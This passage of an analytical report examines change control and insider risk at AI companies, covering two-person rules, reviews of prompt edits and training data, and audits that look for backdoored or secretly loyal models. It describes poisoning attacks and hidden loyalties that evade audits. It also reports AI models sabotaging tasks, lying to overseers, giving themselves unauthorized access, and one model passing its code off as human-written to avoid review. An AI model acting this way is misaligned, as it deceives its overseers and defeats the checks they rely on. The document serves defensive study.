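- block on indirect measures or testers' impressions, even when A/B results look good;
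- add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process;
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release;
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

The last promise addressed a separate failure in communication. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it proactively, and its release notes gave too little detail. Explicit approval of behavior could matter most for later investigations, because a named person would have to approve a model's personality as well as its safety scores. OpenAI did not say who that person would be, or whether outsiders would ever see the name.

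### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's postmortem of April 23, 2026, covers three changes that made Claude Code seem worse to users. Complaints began in early March, and users' measurements later became part of the dispute. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing these complaints from the usual level of complaints, and at first it couldn't reproduce the problem through staff use or evaluations. Each change affected a different group of users at a different time, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

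The first was a deliberate change. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and a message in the product explained the change. The tests were accurate, but Anthropic had wrongly assumed that users would prefer shorter waits to higher intelligence. It added reminders that people could raise the setting, but most left it alone, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

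On March 26, Anthropic introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's record of its earlier reasoning. Two unrelated experiments helped hide it. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. It later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer again, along with the other code needed for context. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. This result is encouraging for automated review, but it covers only one bug, which Anthropic already knew about.

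The third change was a line in the system prompt limiting the length of Claude's text. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, and Anthropic had started adapting Claude Code to it a few weeks before release. The line capped final answers at 100 words and text between tool calls (the points where Claude runs a command or opens a file) at 25 words. It had passed weeks of testing when Anthropic shipped it on April 16, the same day as Opus 4.7. That timing would have made the line's effect hard to spot, since anyone comparing that week with the previous one was also comparing two models.

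Anthropic found the effect by ablation, which means removing lines from the prompt and rerunning the tests to see what each line does. The 3% drop appeared for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line in its April 20 release.

A loss that small is difficult to detect. If two versions of a prompt each attempt 500 randomly chosen tasks and succeed on about 80% of them, chance alone will typically move the difference between their scores by about 2.5 percentage points, so a real drop of three points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Reducing that typical variation to 1.5 points takes roughly 1,400 tasks per version. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the noise, but a company that tests every edit this way still has to run many tasks.

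Anthropic tightened several controls afterwards. It now evaluates every edit to Claude Code's system prompt separately on each model. It also restricts changes made for one model to that model. Anthropic had written the length limit with Opus 4.7 in mind, but the limit also affected users of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also plans for more of its staff to use the exact version the public gets.

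Ablation continues too, though testing one line at a time can miss harmful lines. If two lines each do the same damage, removing either one leaves the damage in place, so both look harmless. Anthropic attributed the lost quality to the length limit in combination with other prompt changes, so some kind of interaction was involved in this case.

Anthropic also promised gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a change runs for a while before wider release, for any change that could reduce intelligence. These safeguards depend on someone recognizing that a change carries that risk. The reasoning-effort change plainly did, but the caching change was meant only to save time and computing, and an engineer could have classed it as harmless in good faith.

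### Releases that went around a review board

In the GPT-4o and Claude Code cases, the company approved the change through its own process. In another documented case, a release skipped the body created to review it. In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release or use in a product, and GPT-4 was among the models they put through this review.

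In 2022, however, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarizes a New Yorker investigation of April 2026, OpenAI had advised against the test and the users did not know which model they were talking to. Microsoft first denied the episode and later confirmed it. Semafor reported that in 2023 Microsoft said its Indian tests had used "earlier models". Fortune (2023) found a post on Microsoft's support forum from November 23, 2022, by a user in India whom the chatbot had called "irrelevant and doomed", though it is not certain that GPT-4 wrote the reply.

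Microsoft confirmed that it made the model available to the public without the board's approval. The approval requirement must therefore have been a rule for people to follow, with no technical lock to enforce it.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, recounts that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell the company's directors about the Indian test. In the winter of 2022, he told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian deployment among the red flags that led the directors to briefly fire Altman in 2023.

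A later dispute concerns whether a model needed review at all. In testimony played in May 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said Altman had told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. She testified that his statement was untrue, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Piedmont Exedra identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo and reports that Musk's lawyer contended Altman released it without a safety review. That claim fits poorly with Murati's testimony, in which the discrepancy came to light and prompted caution.

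According to a report by The Verge, reproduced by techyes, Murati asked Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, what the legal team had decided, and his answer did not match Altman's.

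## Two-person rules in nuclear weapons, banking and AI

Mira Murati was acting on her own initiative when she asked OpenAI's general counsel what the legal team had decided. A two-person rule makes such a check compulsory by requiring a second authorized person to agree before anyone carries out a sensitive action. Armed forces apply the rule to nuclear weapons, banks to payments and trades, and software companies to code. AI companies have begun to apply it to their models, and the organizations that adopted it earlier already know a good deal about how it fails.

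### Nuclear weapons

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) describes the two-person rule for people who handle nuclear weapons. Each unit marks out no-lone zones, where at least two authorized people must be present for any task. Staff must report a violation if a lone person had the opportunity to tamper, even if that person touched nothing. Someone may use a lavatory inside the zone if it gives no access to the weapon and the others know where that person is.

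Both members of a two-person team must know the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect a wrong step promptly. Both also need certification under the Personnel Reliability Program, which screens people for health, conduct and judgment. Two people who hold only interim certification may not pair up, and the person who controls the entrance may not form a team with someone inside. Staff who store tamper seals may not install them. The Air Force allows exceptions in an emergency that immediately threatens people or a weapon, but war exercises do not count as emergencies.

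Missile crews also work under a two-person rule. Their two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed, according to *Two-man rule*, an online reference article. Before turning the keys, the crew checks that the codes in the launch order match codes it already holds. Either member can therefore stop a colleague who wants to launch without an order.

The two-person rule does not apply to the US president's decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the president alone can authorize their use, without anyone's agreement, and proves his identity to the Pentagon with codes printed on a card. Either the secretary of defense or an officer in the Pentagon's command center can confirm that the order came from him. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule it. The president can give the order even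 if every adviser objects, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* (2025). Officers have to obey only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

The checks between the president and the launch keys establish that an order is genuine. A valid order from the president passes through all of them, and the two people who turn the keys have followed the two-person rule perfectly. The president proves his identity with a card, but someone else could be holding it. When Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in a pocket, and the FBI later recovered it from the trash, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Similarly, an approval from an engineer's account shows only that someone used the account.

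Presidential control of nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the military. In 1948 Harry Truman told his defense secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop an atomic bomb. During the Cold War the main argument for it became speed, because a missile attack might leave the president less than ten minutes to decide. Dwight Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. In 1961 John F. Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned that this let a subordinate commander start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Later presidents withdrew these permissions, and the last formal one appears to have ended in 1992, according to the Federation of American Scientists. These reforms greatly reduced the danger from a rogue officer but did not restrain a reckless president.

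### Banking

Banks often call the two people the maker and the checker. The maker enters a payment but cannot release it. The checker compares it with the paperwork and approves or rejects it. Banks also separate trading from settlement. Traders make deals, and a back office confirms each deal with the other party, moves the money and reconciles the accounts. A trader who wants to hide a loss then has to deceive the back office or get help from someone in it.

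In the early 1990s, Nick Leeson ran both trading and settlement at the Singapore futures business of Barings, a London bank more than 200 years old. He hid his losses in an error account numbered 88888 and persuaded London to keep sending money to cover them. The bank's internal auditors warned in 1994 that he held too much power and recommended splitting his job, but managers did not do it in time. When the bank collapsed in February 1995, the losses had reached about £830 million, and the Dutch bank ING bought Barings for £1.

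Separating the jobs makes it harder for one person to commit fraud, but two people can still agree to commit it together. The best recent figures on how often they do come from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body whose members investigate fraud. It analyzes 2,402 cases in which people defrauded their own employers, all investigated by ACFE members between January 2024 and September 2025.

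| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

Almost half of the frauds involved collusion. The partner was another employee in 48% of those cases and a vendor in 29%, so roughly a quarter of all the frauds involved two or more insiders. In technology companies, 54% of cases involved collusion of some kind.

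These figures cannot show how often a checker prevented a fraud, because prevented frauds are not in the sample. They also do not prove that collusion makes frauds bigger, since a large fraud may need more people. But anyone designing a two-person rule should expect some pairs to collude.

ACFE also asked investigators for the main weakness behind each fraud. A third named missing controls, 19% named an override of existing controls, and 18% named a lack of management review. Overrides accounted for about the same share of frauds by junior employees, managers and executives, so the category is much broader than management override. But frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000 and lasted 23 months before detection, compared with about $50,000 and eight months for ordinary employees.

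### Software

Software teams usually configure their code repository to block any change until someone other than its author approves it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this kind of control dual authorization in SP 800-53, its catalog of security controls. NIST advises organizations to consider rotating approvers to reduce the risk of collusion, and to consider the danger of requiring two approvals when public safety needs an immediate response.

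Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a set of graded standards for building software securely, requires two-party review only at the highest level of its source code rules, where two trusted people must agree to every change to the protected version of the code.

Reviewing code does not guarantee that the right code reaches every server, as the trading firm Knight Capital found in 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, sets out what happened:

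- In late July a technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that routed Knight's stock orders, and missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check, and nobody did.
- The new code reused a flag that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it.
- Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded so that it would know when to stop. Knight moved that counter in 2005 without retesting the function.
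- On August 1 the eighth server received orders carrying the flag, ran Power Peg and kept trading without a stopping point.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began to run Power Peg too.

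A second technician would have helped only by comparing the code on each server with the code Knight had approved, because reviewing the new code alone would not have shown that a server was missing it. An AI company that runs a model on thousands of machines has the same problem, so it needs a second person to check the rollout as well as the change.

### A worked example

Suppose 200 people at an AI company can edit a system prompt, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of going rogue and making a harmful edit. The 0.1% is an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The chance that none of them does so in a year is 0.999^200, or about 0.82, which leaves an 18% chance of at least one harmful edit.

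If every edit needs a second approver who stops nine in ten bad edits, each editor's yearly chance of getting a bad edit into the product falls to 0.01%, and the company's falls to about 2%. Also cutting the number of editors from 200 to 20 reduces the company's chance to about 0.2%.

| People who can edit | Second approver | Chance of a bad edit in one year | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | None | 18% | 63% |
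| 200 | Misses one in ten | 2% | 10% |
| 20 | None | 2% | 10% |
| 20 | Misses one in ten | 0.2% | 1% |

In this example, removing 180 people's access helps as much as adding the approver. It may also slow work down less, since approval takes time on every edit, while many of those 180 people probably never need to change the prompt. RAND's report on weight theft similarly recommends that companies reduce the number of people who can access the weights.

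A rogue editor will look for a lenient approver, which can make the one-in-ten figure too low. If nine of ten approvers read every edit carefully and the tenth approves whatever arrives, they miss one bad edit in ten on average. An editor who can choose the approver will choose the tenth every time, and the yearly risk with 200 editors returns to 18%. Assigning approvers at random prevents this. A company also has to treat a rejected edit as a warning. If the editor can resubmit it to someone else, and each approver independently has a one-in-ten chance of missing it, ten attempts give a 65% chance of success.

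Collusion adds to the risk. With 200 editors, there is about a 1.7% chance that at least two go rogue in the same year, nearly as large as the 2% risk from a careless approver. With 20 editors, the chance is only about 0.02%. Two rogue employees would normally have trouble finding each other, since neither can safely ask around, but a foreign intelligence service that recruited both could put them in contact.

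These calculations assume that the approver is free to refuse. Suppose the 20 editors and their approvers report to one executive, who wants a harmful edit and tells an editor to write it and an approver to accept it. If both obey, the approver's chance of stopping the edit falls from nine in ten to zero. An executive with the same 0.1% yearly chance of going rogue would raise the total risk from 0.2% to 0.3%. If the executive's chance were 1%, perhaps because executives have more to gain from a slanted model, the total would be 1.2%, with five-sixths of it due to the executive.

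Adding approvers who report to the same executive would not reduce the risk of management override. The company would need an approver whom the executive cannot direct, dismiss or replace. Management override resembles the president's launch order, except that a company can change its own rules.

### When extra guards weaken security

After the September 11 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make a site less secure for three reasons. Each new guard might be an insider who helps the attackers and so defeats all the other guards (a common-mode error). Guards may shirk because each assumes that somebody else is watching. An organization that feels safer may take more risks, which Sagan called overcompensation.

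Sagan's three problems with redundancy also apply to approving changes. An extra approver is another account for an attacker to steal. An author may be less careful because a reviewer will check the change, and the reviewer may assume that the author tested it. A company that trusts its approval process may let many more people propose edits. The design researcher Don Norman agreed with Sagan in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), and thought that both experts and amateurs often weaken the systems they are trying to protect.

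In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Bunn accepted that guards affect each other's work but argued that nobody knew how much. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards achieve nothing. Bunn thought it more plausible that each added guard reduces the others' effectiveness by a proportion rather than a fixed number of points. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption, treating the guards as independent.

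| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps in every column, including Sagan's, and the columns differ only from the third guard onward. This is a reasonable argument for giving each prompt edit one named approver with enough time to read it, instead of a long list of people who each click "approve".

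Bunn also pointed out that a larger force can make a two-person rule possible, because a tiny one may not have enough people to put two on every critical task. According to Bunn, Russia's nuclear weapons guards work under a three-person rule. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of a generic security system. The results supported Sagan's concerns about common-mode errors and shirking, but not the claim that overcompensation makes security backfire. Because these results depend on the simulation's assumptions, they do not establish how strong the effects are at a real site.

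Bunn suggested that independent teams use the mock attacks already staged at US nuclear sites to measure how guards perform in groups of different sizes. An AI company could do something similar by occasionally submitting a harmful prompt edit as a test and counting how many approvers accept it. That would replace the one-in-ten assumption with a measurement. The company would have to make sure that an approved test edit never reached users.

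### What AI developers say they do

Banerjee and Aarne call for strict access controls and insider threat programs across the systems that AI companies use to build and deploy models. A two-person rule, which engineers often call multi-party authorization, could apply when someone deploys a checkpoint or prompt or changes a training dataset.

A two-person rule would work better for deployments than for training data. The second person can read a prompt, or confirm that a checkpoint's hash matches the one the company tested. Nobody can read a whole training dataset, and a very small part of it can do damage. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers and colleagues planted backdoors in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters using only 250 malicious documents. Someone approving a collection of millions of documents would be unlikely to notice the malicious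 ones. The approval would still establish who added the data and where it came from, which investigators would need later.

Anthropic has said the most about the limits of its own defenses. In May 2025 it began applying AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter protections for models that might help people make chemical, biological or similar weapons. It announced that access to model weights now required two-party authorization and that it had tightened its change management. But that month it also revised its safety policy so that the ASL-3 security standard did not require protection against sophisticated insiders, including employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights.

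Anthropic did not claim that the standard would stop the people best placed to misuse a model. Two-party authorization should still hinder them, and acknowledging that limit is more useful to outsiders than a vague promise of strong security. The standard also addressed the theft of weights, not changes an employee might make to a system prompt. Anthropic issued a third version of the policy in February 2026, so the 2025 wording shows what the company thought it could defend against at the time.

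Besides its rule on approvers for critical infrastructure, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards that are robust against misaligned models and against malicious actors, "either internal or external". Delaney and colleagues quote this passage and also cite the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories commit to protecting against insider threats, including sabotage by the models themselves.

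These are commitments, like xAI's promise to review prompt edits, and outsiders have little evidence of how well they work. The confidential annex that Delaney and colleagues propose for regulators would also describe how companies vet staff, how often people break security rules and which mechanisms prevent misuse. Publishing all this could help a malicious insider get around the defenses, so confidentiality is sensible, but the public would still not know whether a second approver had ever rejected a change. A company could publish its yearly number of rejected changes without revealing much to an attacker.

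### AI agents as authors and reviewers

A two-person rule assumes that people make the changes, which is less and less true at AI companies. Banerjee and Aarne note that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's Claude Code, reported that AI had written all of his code contributions in December 2025. An engineer may therefore be approving work that no human wrote, at a pace that makes careful reading difficult. Delaney and colleagues warn that the pace of automated research could strain human oversight. An approver who receives 100 changes in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each one, so even a careful reviewer may start approving changes without properly checking them.

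Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that an AI model with authorized access poses an insider risk whether it does harm intentionally or by mistake. Their memo is about AI in US government agencies, where many insider programs define an insider as "a person" and so may not cover models. In research settings, models have sabotaged tasks, lied to their overseers and covertly given themselves unauthorized access. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model that behaves this way in artificial tests may not do so in ordinary use. Approvals are an obvious target. Mythos 5, for example, passed off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

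Unlike a tired engineer, an AI reviewer can read every line of every change, and it does not hold back objections to avoid annoying a colleague. In Anthropic's back-test, a newer model found a bug that people had missed, which suggests that such reviews can add something. The argument against counting the AI as the second person is that it may not be independent.

If the same model writes and reviews a change, both steps are likely to share the same blind spots, an example of Sagan's common-mode error. In the fictional attack that Banerjee and Aarne describe, a reviewer running on the same weights as the poisoned coding model might pass every flaw that model planted. Using a different company's model would reduce this problem, although models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes.

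The reviewer is also a deployed model, with a system prompt and weights that somebody can change. An employee who can edit the reviewer's instructions can arrange an approval without persuading anyone. Delaney and colleagues list corrupting AI-based evaluators among the ways a rogue person or model could sabotage a company's research. Any change to the reviewer would therefore also need approval from two people.

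The U.S. Air Force allows an unqualified person into a no-lone zone only for a specific task and with an escort of two qualified people. SLSA, which defines a trusted person as a human, requires two human reviewers when a trusted human did not submit the change. By the same reasoning, when an AI agent writes a change to a prompt or a training run, two people should approve it, in addition to any AI review.

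An extra check helps only if people keep doing their own checking. In the example of the 200 editors, suppose the human approver misses one bad edit in ten and an AI reviewer misses one in five. If their mistakes are independent, only one bad edit in fifty gets past both, and the yearly risk falls from 2% to 0.4%. If the human starts approving whatever the AI has passed, one bad edit in five gets through, and the yearly risk rises to about 4%, twice what it was before the company added the AI.

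Letting agents handle a change from start to finish is probably fine for a typo in a help page, but not for a live system prompt. An engineer who asks one agent to write a prompt edit and another to approve it is directing both, as the executive did in the worked example, so only one person is behind the edit. Many companies will still be tempted to let agents handle small changes alone, because waiting for two people is slow.

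## What a reviewer can see in a proposed change

A second approver is useful only if that person can tell a bad change from a good one. This is easiest for a prompt edit, harder for a fine-tune, and hardest for a new checkpoint. For a fine-tune, the reviewer gets a set of training examples, often tens of thousands.

### Prompt edits

A reviewer can catch a crude abuse by reading the text. Any colleague who read the line telling Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump would have understood its purpose. Predicting how strongly a line will affect the model is harder. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5.2, which Willison quoted in November 2026, adding one sentence to a prompt raised how often the model merged duplicated code on small coding tasks from under 10% of runs to about 75%.

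A very large edit can also have little effect. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Those evaluations might not detect a change in tone or in how often the model asks for permission, so the edit may have had unmeasured effects, as the limit on answer length did at first.

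A reviewer who sees only the edited line can't tell what it will conflict with once the software assembles the whole request. When Anthropic's staff read transcripts of their own work with Claude Code, they found single requests with conflicting instructions, such as one to leave documentation as appropriate and another not to add comments.

Even a prompt edit that looks cosmetic can change a model's behavior. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) collects earlier experiments in which models gave different answers to the same task after researchers changed the prompt's format or the order of its examples. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) measured how far different instructions altered the internal processing of 17 models, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Instructions about persona and format altered it deeply, while safety instructions barely did. Deeper alterations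 tended to come with larger changes in behavior (a correlation of 0.76). A reviewer may therefore underestimate the effect of a line giving the model a personality and overestimate the effect of one telling it to be careful. The largest commercial models may respond differently, but the finding is a good reason to show reviewers test results along with the text.

### Reading and sampling training data

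If a team proposes a fine-tune on 50,000 examples and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to read each one, reading them all would take about 417 hours, or more than ten working weeks. That is too long to spend on every update, so the reviewer reads a random sample.

A sample of 1,000 is 2% of the data, so each bad example has a 98% chance of being left out. If there are 250 bad examples, the chance that the sample includes none of them is about 0.98^250, or 0.6%. If there are 25, it is about 0.98^25, or 60%.

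| Examples read | Reading time | Chance of missing all of 250 bad examples | Chance of missing all of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 hours | 8% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 8 hours | 0.6% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 42 hours | Almost zero | 7% |
| 10,000 | 83 hours | Almost zero | 0.4% |
| All 50,000 | 417 hours | Zero | Zero |

How worrying this is depends on how many bad examples it takes to do damage. The best evidence is the experiment with 250 malicious documents that Banerjee and Aarne cite, from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 models from scratch at four sizes and mixed 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents into each training set. The documents were meant to teach a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input.

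The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data for the largest models, which had 13 billion parameters.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. The attack's success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether the training data included 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally and scored about as well on standard benchmarks, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the hidden behavior.

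Larger datasets are therefore harder to check without being harder to poison. If the same 250 bad examples were in a set of 500,000, a sample of 1,000 would miss all of them 61% of the time.

The figure of 250 may not apply to every kind of attack. Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviors and did not test whether a backdoor would survive the safety training that companies apply afterwards. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. A more complicated behavior may also need many more examples, which would give a reviewer more to find.

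In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to covertly favor a particular politician. If a user showed extreme views that would benefit this politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise, it behaved as a normal assistant. The loyalty appeared in roughly 70% of the test conversations designed to bring it out, but only after training on the full set of about 60,000 conversations. By comparison, a simple backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase was fully in place after fewer than 1,000 examples.

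### When bad examples do not look bad

The calculation above assumes that a reviewer recognizes every bad example in the sample. If the reviewer recognizes only one in ten, the chance of missing all 250 rises from 0.6% to about 61%. The reviewer will probably also be less careful by the 900th example of the day than at the start.

An AI model can read all the training data without tiring. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random conversations from each of several training sets and had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, rate how concerning each conversation was. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at about 3%, one of three.

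In each of those sets, the monitor gave its top rating to two innocent conversations, or about 2% of them. Across the three sets, it caught about 40% of the poisoned ones. At those rates, a monitor that read all 50,000 examples in the earlier calculation would flag about 1,000 innocent ones and 100 of the 250 bad ones, which a person could read in about nine hours. If only 25 examples were bad, it would still flag about ten of them, whereas a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. These rates are very rough because they come from a handful of conversations, but screening by AI looks far better than sampling by hand.

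The poisoned conversations in this test encouraged political violence and similar acts, so they were fairly easy to recognize. Other experiments suggest that training data can carry a trait with no visible sign of it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design:

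1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with, for example, cats.
2. They ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a "student" model on what is left, without showing it the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favorite animal.

The student sometimes answers that it is the cat. A reviewer who read all of the student's training data would have seen only lists of three-digit numbers.

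Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile when they repeated the experiment on models with public weights. It vanished when they retrained all of a model's weights instead of training a small set of added ones, and they did not find it at all in Llama 3.1. It also depended on context. With the system prompt used in training, one student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers about favorite animals, up from 9% before training. Without the system prompt, the figure was about 13%. They conclude that this is an unreliable way for traits to spread.

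That is reassuring about accidents, but less so about OpenAI's models, in which Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably. OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not study the cause there. The practical lesson for a reviewer is to ask where the data came from, since the teacher's preference for cats was undetectable in the numbers but obvious from its instructions.

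### Anthropic's retired data check

In an October 19, 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic wrote that it had run an oversight process on a representative sample of its post-training data and reward signals. It wanted to check that they agreed with Claude's constitution, the company's published account of how its models should behave. The process found nothing that existing reviews were not already catching, so Anthropic no longer runs it routinely. A recent rerun on a sample of training data again flagged nothing.

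On a favorable reading, the existing reviews work. A second check that never adds anything takes up staff time, and if Sagan's argument about guards applies here, the check could even make the first reviewers less careful. Anthropic also deserves some credit for reporting that it had dropped a safety measure and explaining why.

A less favorable reading is that the process could not have found the problems that matter most. If a reviewer checks 1,000 of 50,000 examples and finds nothing wrong, the rest could still contain up to about 150 bad ones, even if the reviewer recognizes every bad example. The roadmap doesn't give the size of Anthropic's sample, and it gives no sign that staff planted known bad examples to see whether the process would flag them. The process also compared the data with the constitution, which is a sensible way to find rewards that teach the wrong values by mistake,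 but a saboteur would try to make the data look acceptable by that standard.

A test with planted examples would help a lot in deciding between these readings. Until Anthropic publishes one, its existing result is decent evidence that the extra check was redundant for honest mistakes, but weak evidence about sabotage. The company still plans to use monitoring, and by January 1, 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for concerning behavior by human and AI insiders.

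### Questioning a finished checkpoint

Reviewers usually question a new model and study its answers, because they cannot read the checkpoint itself. Lamerton and Roger tried this on their disloyal models of three sizes. They asked the models directly about hidden loyalties, gave them the beginning of an answer to finish, and had them write the user's side of a conversation. They also varied how much the auditor knew at the start.

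When the auditors did not know which politician the model favored, none of these techniques worked on any model, even if the auditors knew what kind of user triggered the behavior. Once they knew the politician, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time. Petri, an automated tool in which one AI model conducts long interviews with another, also could not reliably tell the disloyal models from the originals unless it was given both the politician and the circumstances. Even then the results were unclear, because the smallest original model, which had not been trained to be loyal, also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its interviews.

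An auditor can get around this by trying suspects one at a time and comparing the results. With 20 possible beneficiaries, 20 possible circumstances and 20 interviews for each combination, that takes 8,000 interviews. A reviewer inside an AI company could start from a shorter list, since the company, its owner and its home government are obvious candidates. Lamerton and Roger had few interviews and answers, and their models did not always show the loyalty under questioning, which made it harder to detect.

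In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of behaviors. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation, or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, again Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could list ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if at least one was correct.

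With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a helper model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse than the best prompting tools. Success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the hidden behavior. In the hardest group, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

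Sometimes the investigator had the evidence but misread it. One model grew wildly more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. A tool's summary described this directly, but the investigator mistook the behavior for flattery. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 would probably make fewer such mistakes, and much stronger models now exist.

Human auditors have had mixed results as well. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective. In another, auditors testing for models that deliberately underperform correctly classified only one model in five.

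Real updates could be harder to audit than these test models, because researchers deliberately trained a single behavior into each test model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that such narrow training leaves visible traces in a model's internal activity. A company's update mixes many aims, as OpenAI's GPT-4o updates did, and the traces of each aim may be fainter.

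### Comparing the model before and after

A reviewer who is approving an update has an advantage over most of these auditors, which is access to the previous version. Researchers call the comparison of two versions model diffing, and it has improved quickly. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, propose a method that needs no access to the model's internals. It uses the score that a language model gives to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it writes one:

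1. Take about 1,000 passages of ordinary web text, and use the first 30 tokens of each.
2. At every position, run both versions and subtract the old score from the new one for every possible next token.
3. Keep the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at that position.
4. Count which tokens turn up most often across all the positions.

The idea is that a model trained on cake recipes will be slightly more likely to produce the word "cake", even in the middle of a news story. Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a model that researchers had trained first to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI scoring systems reward, and then to hide them. The resulting tokens included "chocolate", which matched a belief that such systems prefer recipes containing chocolate, and "Kotlin", a programming language mentioned in another. One pass found words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. Teams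 of people had earlier spent tens of hours on this kind of model, and some had failed.

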